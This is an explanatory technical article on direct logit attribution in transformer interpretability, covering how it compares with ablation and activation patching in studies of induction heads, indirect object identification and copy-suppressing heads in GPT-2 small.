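# Direct logit attribution in the studies of induction heads, indirect object identification and copy suppression

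## Measuring what one attention head adds to the model's output

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much one part of a transformer language model adds directly to the score of a possible next word. The part is usually an attention head, one of the many small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. DLA is a method in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. It descends from the logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens converts the model's internal state at an intermediate layer into a prediction. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains that DLA extends this from the whole state to the separate contributions of single heads and neurons.

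Three studies applied direct logit attribution (DLA), or a similar method, to particular heads. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model GPT-2 small completes a sentence that breaks off just before a name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, and the missing name is "Mary". They used path patching to locate the heads that produce the name, and DLA-style projections to test what those heads write. McDougall and colleagues (2023) devoted a paper to one head of the same model, which lowers the scores of certain words already in the text.

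### From tokens to logits

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later component computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components added.

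GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel, for a total of 144 heads. In each layer, the heads are followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the residual stream at each position separately. L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero; Wang and colleagues write it as 10.7.

Only attention heads move information between positions. What a head adds to the stream at position i is

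h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

Here x_j is the head's input from position j, which is either i or an earlier position. The attention weights A_ij are positive and sum to one over j. The head's QK circuit sets these weights by comparing the two positions. Its OV circuit, the fixed matrix W_OV, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The two circuits can vary independently, so a head may contribute nothing to a word's score either because it attends elsewhere or because it attends to the right position but writes something irrelevant to that word.

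After the last layer, the model applies a final layer normalization (layer norm) and then the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one vector, W_U[t], for each token t in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalized stream with W_U[t] is the logit of token t, its raw score. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

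### One term per component

DLA relies on the fact that the final residual stream at the last position, x, is a sum of component outputs. In GPT-2 small, x is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Without layer norm, the logit of token t would be x · W_U[t], and this dot product would split into 157 terms, one for each vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines DLA in this form, as a component's output multiplied by the token's unembedding vector.

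Layer norm complicates the picture. It computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

where γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and γ and β do not change from prompt to prompt. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division by σ(x) folds into the neighbouring weights. The division does not, because σ depends on all 157 vectors at once. The usual remedy is to run the model, record σ, and treat the recorded number as a constant. For a component with output c this gives

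DLA(c, t) = (γ ⊙ (c − mean(c)) / σ) · W_U[t]

and the logit of t is the sum of these terms over all components, plus a fixed bias β · W_U[t]. Researchers still work this way: *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same fixed-scale step.

The sum is exact for the run that supplied σ. Each term only approximates how much the logit would change if the component were removed, because removing it would also change σ. The bias belongs to no component and can be sizeable. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that in GPT-2 small the bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, when the whole gap between the two names is about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged cancels the bias.

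Researchers can use the same arithmetic to divide a single head's DLA among the earlier words it attends to, because the head's output is a sum over those words' positions.

A single logit has one awkward property: it has no absolute scale. Adding a constant k to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^k, and the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. A component could therefore raise the logit of "Mary" by 2, raise every other logit by 2 as well, and leave the prediction unchanged. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, deal with this by subtracting the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from W_U[t]. The commoner solution is the logit difference. In the sentence about Mary and John, the right answer is the indirect object (IO), "Mary", and the chosen wrong answer is the repeated subject (S), "John". A component's contribution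 to the difference is

DLA(c, IO) − DLA(c, S) = (γ ⊙ (c − mean(c)) / σ) · (W_U[IO] − W_U[S])

and a constant drops out at once, because (logit(IO) + k) − (logit(S) + k) = logit(IO) − logit(S). The logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model scored IO above S in 99.3% of them. At a difference of 3.56, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

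Subtracting one name's logit from the other's also removes contributions that don't affect the choice between the names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose the right one.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the mean, γ and β. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the recorded σ is 2, and the only components are three heads. Let W_U["Mary"] be (3, 1) and W_U["John"] be (1, 3), so W_U["Mary"] − W_U["John"] = (2, −2).

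| Head | Output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |

The first entry is (2 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 2 = 3.0, and the others are calculated in the same way. Head A shifts the difference towards the correct name. Head B adds the same large amount to the logits of "Mary" and "John", so it contributes nothing to the difference. Head C lowers both logits, but that of "Mary" by more, so its contribution is negative. Adding 5 to both logits would give 8.5 and 7.5, leaving the difference at 1.

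The separate columns are worth keeping because a component can raise the logit difference by raising the right answer's logit or by lowering the wrong answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking the individual logits to see which has happened.

### Ablation and activation patching

A head's output stays in the residual stream, which feeds every later component as well as the unembedding. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) leaves out layer norm and writes the logits as W_U a + W_U R(a), where a is the head's output and R is all the computation that follows. DLA measures only the first term, the direct effect. A component at an earlier position has no direct effect, because only the stream at the last position feeds the next-token logits.

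Direct logit attribution omits a head's effects through later layers, which can be large. A later head may amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and a later MLP may convert an apparently irrelevant output into one that favours the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks both omissions as more serious errors for early heads than the treatment of layer norm, and notes that cancellation can give the direct score the wrong sign. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found that late heads in Gemma had a direct contribution of zero. Removing them still changed the model's preference between the two signs on one type of problem, because they acted through later MLPs.

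DLA can also overstate a component's importance. In the model examined in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

For these reasons, researchers pair DLA with interventions, in which they change a component's output and run the rest of the model. The simplest is ablation, or knockout. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and they object that zero is an arbitrary value because later components may depend on the ordinary average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation substitutes that average. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name belongs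 in this place but not which name it was.

Ablation shows whether the model's output depends on a component, directly or indirectly, but not which token's logit the component itself raises or lowers. A head with a small DLA and a large ablation effect probably works through later components. If the DLA is large but ablating the head has little effect, other heads may be making up for its loss, which is called self-repair.

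Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from a run on another prompt. Nanda uses two prompts that differ in one word. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary"; in the corrupted prompt the second clause begins with "Mary", and the answer is "John". The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the outputs of its components.
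2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one output with its saved clean value, and recompute everything that comes after it.

Zhang and Nanda express the result as the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores, with 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether the patched value is enough to bring back the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs the original value. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the two directions are not symmetric. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one of them changes nothing.

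Unlike DLA, patching can follow a particular piece of information through the model. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one position and layer at a time, and found that the information about who was giving was at the second subject word in the early layers and moved to the final word in layers 7 and 8. DLA at the final word would miss where the information was before it moved. However, patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses components that matter equally for both, such as those that make the model expect a name.

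Comparing prompts can also reveal contributions that stay constant whether or not the task is present. Chen and colleagues start from DLA scores and pass the credit backwards through the network. First-layer components received high credit on every prompt. On matched prompts without the indirect object task, credit to the heads with an established causal role fell sharply, while first-layer credit stayed about the same. A large contribution on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a component helps perform the task on that prompt.

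### Testing the layer norm approximation

DLA can misstate even a head's direct effect, because it holds σ fixed. In the two-dimensional example, removing head B changes the stream from (2, 1) to (1, 0). Suppose σ then falls from 2 to 1. The new logits are 3 for "Mary" and 1 for "John", so the difference rises from 1 to 2. Head B's true direct effect on the difference was therefore −1, although its DLA was zero. It had made the stream longer, which shrank the other heads' contributions.

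Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this error in GPT-2 small. They compared DLA with the direct effect

DE(c) = LN(x) · W_U[t] − LN(x − c) · W_U[t]

which subtracts the component from the final residual stream and recomputes the layer norm, while everything the later components wrote stays as it was. They did this for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens of general text, with the correct next token as t. Their error measure, the normalized mean absolute error, is the average size of DLA − DE divided by the average size of DE. In the original model it was 49.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 66%. DLA thus missed the direct effect by roughly half of that effect's typical size.

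The authors then built a version of the model without layer norm. They replaced σ with a fixed average one layer norm at a time, fine-tuning in between, because removing all of them at once broke the model. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, the model still predicted text well, with a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.10 for the original. The error in this model was 0.00%, because the formulas for DLA and DE are the same when the scale is fixed.

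Baroni and colleagues also trained a control, in case fine-tuning itself had made the heads easier to measure. The control was fine-tuned for the same number of steps with the same learning rate schedule, but kept its layer norms. Its error was 57.85%, slightly above the original model's, so the improvement came from removing layer norm rather than from fine-tuning itself. They warn that the internals of the model without layer norm are similar but not identical to the original's, so a head may behave differently in the two.

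How much should this worry a reader of the three studies? Subtracting the two formulas gives

DLA − DE = (what the rest of the stream contributes, before division by σ) × (1/σ′ − 1/σ)

where σ′ is the scale after the component's removal. The error grows with the logit that everything else produces, and with how far the component's removal shifts the scale. It therefore differs between heads and prompts, and between a single logit and a logit difference. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, where the contribution of the rest may be of quite another size than in the difference between two names. Their measure also pools the errors of all heads before dividing, so it gives no percentage for each head and does not test whether DLA puts the heads in the right order.

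The studies did not all treat the scale the same way. McDougall and colleagues held it fixed, according to Baroni and colleagues. Wang and colleagues left it out of their projections and acknowledged that the resulting dot products lack the proper scaling. The approximations they tried were complicated and gave similar correlations. The 49% figure is an average over 144 heads on general text, not the error for a name mover, an induction head or L10H7 on the prompts where researchers studied them.

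## Induction heads: copying scores, logit attribution and ablation

An induction head raises the logit of token B when B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat". The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in ordinary text.

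Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer models with attention heads but no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for them in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. They used a DLA calculation to help define an induction head, and ablation to test the hypothesis.

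### How the head finds the right token

An induction head has to attend to B because A came before it. A head in the first layer cannot do this, because the residual stream at B's position does not yet contain any information about the preceding token.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before and copies information about that token forward, so B's position carries a record that A preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head's QK circuit compares the current token, A, with these records and finds the match at B. Its OV circuit then copies B to the current position, which raises B's logit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the first A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

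"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the need for two layers by changing the architecture so that each head could mix the key at each position with the key at the position before, in a proportion learned during training. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a closer test on two-layer models, which compared the increase in loss from ablating a head with the increase from replacing its attention with an idealized pattern. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss added by ablation. For the induction head, attending to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

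DLA attributes none of the prediction of B to the previous-token head, because that head affects the logits only by changing where the induction head attends.

### The copying score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out a simpler head that attends to any earlier word that would plausibly come next.

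The prefix matching score uses attention weights alone. The authors repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of attention that went to the positions an induction head should pick. The copying score is a DLA calculation:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones.
2. Multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct contribution to every logit.
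3. Subtract the mean contribution over the vocabulary.
4. Set negative values to zero (a ReLU), so that only the raised logits remain.
5. Divide the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all tokens in the sample.

If d_t is the head's contribution to the logit of token t after step 3, and a is the attended token, the ratio is

ReLU(d_a) / Σ_t ReLU(d_t)

The score is rescaled to run from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the attended token, and is averaged over 10 samples.

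Taking a ratio avoids one difficulty with DLA, because the layer norm scale σ multiplies all of a head's contributions at a position by the same factor and therefore cancels. However, the score doesn't measure the size of a head's effect, so a head that barely raises the right logit can score as high as one that dominates the prediction. It also ignores any logits the head lowers. The authors checked the score against the weights of small attention-only models, where it correlated well with the proportion of positive eigenvalues in a head's OV matrix, a mathematical sign of copying. They also acknowledged mistakenly leaving out the special token that normally starts a text, which caused some heads that did prefix matching on real text to score unusually low.

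In their models, heads with high prefix matching scores usually had positive copying scores too. A few such heads in the larger models had negative copying scores, and these resemble the copy-suppressing head L10H7 in GPT-2 small.

### Attribution to single earlier tokens

The copying score describes a head's behaviour on random tokens. To see what a head does in a real passage, Olsson and colleagues split its DLA among the earlier positions. Each position j has a value vector v_j, which the head multiplies by its attention weight and by an output matrix W_O. The contribution of position j to the logit of token t, when the model is predicting from position i, is

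A_ij (W_O v_j) · W_U[t]

with the average over the vocabulary subtracted, as in the copying score. They call this "direct-path" attribution. In their interactive figures, red marks the tokens a head attends to and blue marks the tokens that contribute to the prediction.

They used these figures to examine three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. All three met the definition of an induction head on random tokens.

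| Head | Copying score | Prefix matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head, in layer 21, repeated names and whole sentences from the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Given one sentence in English, French and German, the translation head, in layer 7, attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation. The pattern-matching head was tested on invented lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct category, even though the words usually differed.

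DLA may understate what the translation head does. The head's direct contributions favoured the correct translation overall, but it often attended to the right foreign word without directly raising the logit of the translated one. The authors suspect that later layers process its output further, which DLA does not measure. That would fit with the head's copying score of only 0.20 and the more than thirty layers after it. They did not test this by intervening on the head, and they offer all three cases as examples that make a wider role for induction heads plausible.

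In another comment on the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same two criteria to public models. He found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards, including L21H20 in GPT-2 XL and L12H0 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. When he repeated a paragraph, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed its earlier occurrence in the first. The replication confirms that heads fitting the definition exist outside Anthropic's models, but attention and attribution do not measure how much those models depend on them.

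Logit attribution was less useful for explaining why models trained on repeated data became worse at copying. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on text in which a small part was repeated many times. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful frequency, the models copied a passage as badly as normal models with a third of the parameters, while their general loss matched that of models only about 15% smaller. To find out whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, they compared logit attributions in a damaged and a normal two-layer attention-only model, and found only weak signs of both.

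The loss on individual tokens was easier to interpret. Partway through the word "unDursleyish", the healthy model gave the token "ley" a 68% probability, while the damaged model gave it 0.4%. DLA would have been most helpful if one head's contribution had fallen sharply, but here several small changes seem to have added up to a large one.

### Checking by ablation

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The difference was small early in training. It then grew abruptly to about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) in every model with more than one layer, just as induction heads formed. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the authors removed heads one at a time by a method they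 call pattern-preserving ablation:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again on the same text, replace the chosen head's output with zeros, and force every head to use its saved pattern.
3. Compare the losses of the two runs.

In the second run, later heads attend to the same places as before but copy from a residual stream that lacks the ablated head's output. The method therefore preserves the ablated head's effect on where later heads attend. This makes it a poor test of a previous-token head, which mainly affects another head's attention.

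It suits an induction head much better. Once the attention patterns are fixed, every head is a linear function of the stream. In an attention-only model, the final stream is then a sum over all paths through the heads, and ablating one head subtracts every path that passes through it. A head in the last layer has only one path, straight to the unembedding. If its output is h and the final stream is x, ablation changes the stream to x − h, and with the layer norm scale held fixed the logit of each token t changes by

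−DLA(h, t)

In the paper's attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer, so ablating one subtracts exactly the term that DLA measures, up to layer norm. The two methods are therefore not independent checks on that term. Ablation also measures the head's effect on the model's loss over thousands of ordinary texts, which cannot be inferred from the logit of one token in one passage.

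In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning. The authors attribute this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that only the earlier context can help predict.

They ran these ablations only on their small models, which had one to six layers, because the compute required grows faster than model size. They judged the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning to be strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium but only correlational for large models. MLPs weaken the argument because the logits are no longer a sum of separate contributions from heads. Ablating a head might disrupt an MLP just by changing the input it normally receives, or might have little effect because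 the MLP can use the output of a second, similar head instead. They called the evidence strong in both kinds of small model for the weaker claim that induction heads provide some in-context learning.

### When later heads erase the contribution

With the translation head, DLA probably missed work that later layers completed. It can also credit a head with a contribution that later layers remove. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. To track how much of a head's output b remained in a later vector a, they used the projection ratio

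PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 when the output is fully present, 0 when it is absent, and negative when a points the opposite way.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of head L0H2 stayed in the residual stream at a ratio of about 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they cancelled 90.7% of L0H2's output in the median case. When L0H2's output was subtracted only from the input that these six heads copy from, the ratio after layer 2 stayed at 0.91. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to L0H2's output, not a coincidence of direction.

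DLA attributes the writing and the erasing to different heads. Janiak and colleagues measured how much L0H2 and the erasing heads each contributed to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 texts. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

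They also built four prompts to show how this could mislead someone. They picked tokens whose unembedding vectors happened to align with L0H2's output and wrote sentences that end naturally in those tokens. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", after which the model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. According to DLA, L0H2 helped produce the answer. But in 300 trials, replacing L0H2's input with unrelated text hardly changed its DLA. The same replacement strongly affected four other heads with high DLA scores.

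The authors conclude from this that L0H2 makes no direct contribution to these predictions. The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, that L0H2 pushes towards "bottom" whatever the sentence is about, so its score isn't evidence that it computed the answer. L0H2 does add a term to the logits, but layer 2 cancels most of it. The authors recommend testing DLA on prompts with different correct answers, where a constant push averages out, and combining it with activation patching.

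Pattern-preserving ablation should also expose this kind of cancellation, since the layer 2 heads would recompute their outputs with much less to erase. No later head can erase the output of an induction head in the last layer of an attention-only model. The risk is greater in the 24-layer and 40-layer models of Olsson and colleagues, where most induction heads formed in the first half of the network. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so it is still unknown how often erasure distorts DLA for other heads and models.

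### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ablations, which the 2022 study lacked, to revisit the claim about large models. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find FV heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

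The top 2% of heads by each measure hardly overlapped, and in seven models no head was in both groups. But FV heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high FV scores. Ablating induction heads could therefore remove some FV heads by accident. To control for this, each ablation spared the top heads of the other type.

With that control, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks only slightly, about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads reduced it substantially. Each few-shot prompt gave ten worked examples and a new question. The measure used in 2022 was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed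 as models grew.

This revises the 2022 hypothesis without overturning its best evidence. Olsson and colleagues had chosen the loss measure explicitly and had causal results only for small models. The 2025 ablations undermine extending those results from that measure to few-shot learning, and from small models to large ones. It is harder to reconcile the 2022 evidence with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that, in models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of ablation changed the loss measure much more than random ablation did. However, the methods differ, because Yin and Steinhardt replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros and removed heads in groups. Their induction score also uses attention alone, without the copying test, so a head that attends to the right token but lowers its logit would count as an induction head.

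Later work points to the same division of labour. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with a grown model, whose depth increased during training, and a looped model, which reuses some of its layers. In all three, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did. Over a context of 4,096 tokens, the damage to prediction from ablating FV heads largely levelled off, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger in the grown and looped models.

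## Name movers and negative name movers in indirect object identification

An induction head predicts the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this rule would favour "the", because "the" came after the earlier "to". Wang and colleagues describe a different rule, which yields "Mary" and which a person could follow: find all the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry out these steps.

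*Interpretability in the Wild* uses sentences generated from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the indirect object (IO) sometimes before and sometimes after the subject (S). GPT-2 small almost always gives IO a higher logit than S, with an average difference of 3.56, but the probability of IO averages only 49% because words such as "the" and "them" can also come next. The comparison prompts, which are also used for mean ablation, contain three unrelated names, for example "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so nothing in the prompt indicates which name is the answer.

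### Path patching from a head to the logits

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the heads that affect the logits without going through other heads. For one head and one pair of prompts, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the comparison prompt, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again. At the final word, replace the chosen head's output with its output from the comparison prompt. Hold all other heads at their saved original outputs, but let the MLPs and layer norms recompute.
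3. Convert the resulting final residual stream into logits, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

With the other heads held fixed, the chosen head can affect the logits only through the residual stream, either directly at the unembedding or through later MLPs. "Interpretability in the Wild" averages the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. If the logit difference drops, the head's normal output was favoring the correct name.

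Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced it, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it. "Interpretability in the Wild" calls the three helpful heads name movers and the two harmful ones negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, not DLA, in their published search for these heads, although the abstract of their conference version lists projections among the methods of discovery.

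### When path patching and DLA agree

Path patching measures a change between two prompts and includes the response of later MLPs. DLA reads a single run and counts only what the head itself writes towards the logits. If the MLPs and the layer norm scale also stayed fixed, path patching would change the logit difference by

DLA(head's output on the comparison prompt) − DLA(head's output on the original prompt)

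with both terms measured along the original prompt's W_U[IO] − W_U[S]. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive the same relation for whole layers. They note that the replacement output usually contributes almost nothing to the answer, which leaves minus the DLA of the original output.

The invented example below shows one case of agreement and two of disagreement. All numbers are contributions to the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", with the layer norm scale fixed.

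| Head | DLA, original prompt | DLA, comparison prompt | Added by later MLPs in response, original prompt only | Change from path patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Q | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R | +0.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −2.0 |

DLA attributes 2 logits to head P, and patching the head removes them, so the two methods agree. Head Q raises the "Mary" logit whatever the sentence is about, so its contribution shows up in DLA but not in patching. Head R adds little to the "Mary" logit directly, but later MLPs turn its output into a further 1.5 logits, which DLA attributes to the MLPs. Later MLPs can also counteract a head. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, late MLPs often lowered the logit of the most likely token, and lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted that token was removed.

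*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the TransformerLens software library, repeats the search with DLA. It uses eight prompts, made from four sentences that each appear twice, once with each of the two names as subject. The mean logit difference is 3.55. DLA on the logit difference shows strongly positive contributions from L9H6 and L9H9 and strongly negative ones from L10H7 and L11H10. These are four of the five heads that path patching found. The notebook does not single out the fifth, L10H0, but mentions weaker contributions from other name movers.

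L9H9 alone contributes 2.99 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. L10H7 contributes about −1.9, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven. The MLP layers contribute little directly, which is probably why the two methods agree so well on this task.

DLA may be less useful for deciding where a circuit ends. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found that, in transformers that fit mathematical formulas to data, circuits chosen by DLA were consistently larger than those chosen by patching. The paper also points out that any cut-off for the DLA scores is arbitrary.

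### What the name movers write

Path patching shows that the name movers help produce the right answer, but it doesn't show how. Wang and colleagues first examined the heads' attention from the final word and found that its average weight on IO was 0.59. This suggested that the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

To test this, "Interpretability in the Wild" computed the dot product of each head's output with W_U[IO] and W_U[S]. It plotted the results against the head's attention to each name, summing its attention to the two occurrences of S. More attention to a name went with more output in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples.

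These dot products are DLA without the layer norm scale. Leaving out the scale probably matters little, because this can distort the correlation only to the extent that the scale varies between prompts. In the eight prompts of the TransformerLens notebook, the scale varied by less than a fifth, from 16.4 to 19.6.

The correlation comes from sentences in which the heads choose where to attend. The copy score removes that choice:

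1. Take the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name.
3. Apply the final layer norm and the unembedding, and check whether the name is among the five highest logits.

All three name movers passed this check in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the sign of the OV matrix was reversed for the negative name movers, the name was among the top five in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative name movers therefore attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logits of those names.

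*MURANO* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such experiments, reproduced much of this. Replacing head outputs with those from a corrupted prompt identified the same three helpful and two harmful heads. In its own projection test, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 96% to 100% of cases. Attention to IO varied more among the name movers, from 0.81 for L9H9 to 0.46 for L10H0.

The heads' copying isn't limited to names. Wang and colleagues found that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, most name movers raised the logit of the correct next token, while the negative name movers lowered it.

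### S-inhibition heads and the position signal

A high copy score doesn't explain why a name mover copies "Mary" rather than "John", because it would copy either name if it attended to it. Other heads direct its attention to "Mary" by changing its query, the vector that determines what a head attends to. DLA can't identify these heads because they act through the name movers' queries.

Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by path patching from each head to the name movers' queries. L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 had a clear effect. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from IO towards the first mention of S, hence the heads' name. In *MURANO*, patching the queries lowered the logit difference through only two of the three name movers, L9H9 and L10H0, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. It slightly raised the logit difference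 through the third, L9H6.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly from the final word to the second mention of S. They pass on a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first appeared. "Interpretability in the Wild" separates the two signals by altering the sentences. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal. Changing the giver to Mary in the original sentence inverts both.

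They then used activation patching to replace the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those from the altered sentences. They still measured the logit difference between the original sentence's IO and S.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model predicted "John" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary". The name movers now attended to "John" and copied it. DLA on this run would show that the name movers wrote the wrong name, but not that four earlier heads caused them to.

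The values in the table are approximately 2.31p + 0.99t, with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Here p is the position signal and t is the token signal. Each is 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and t is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

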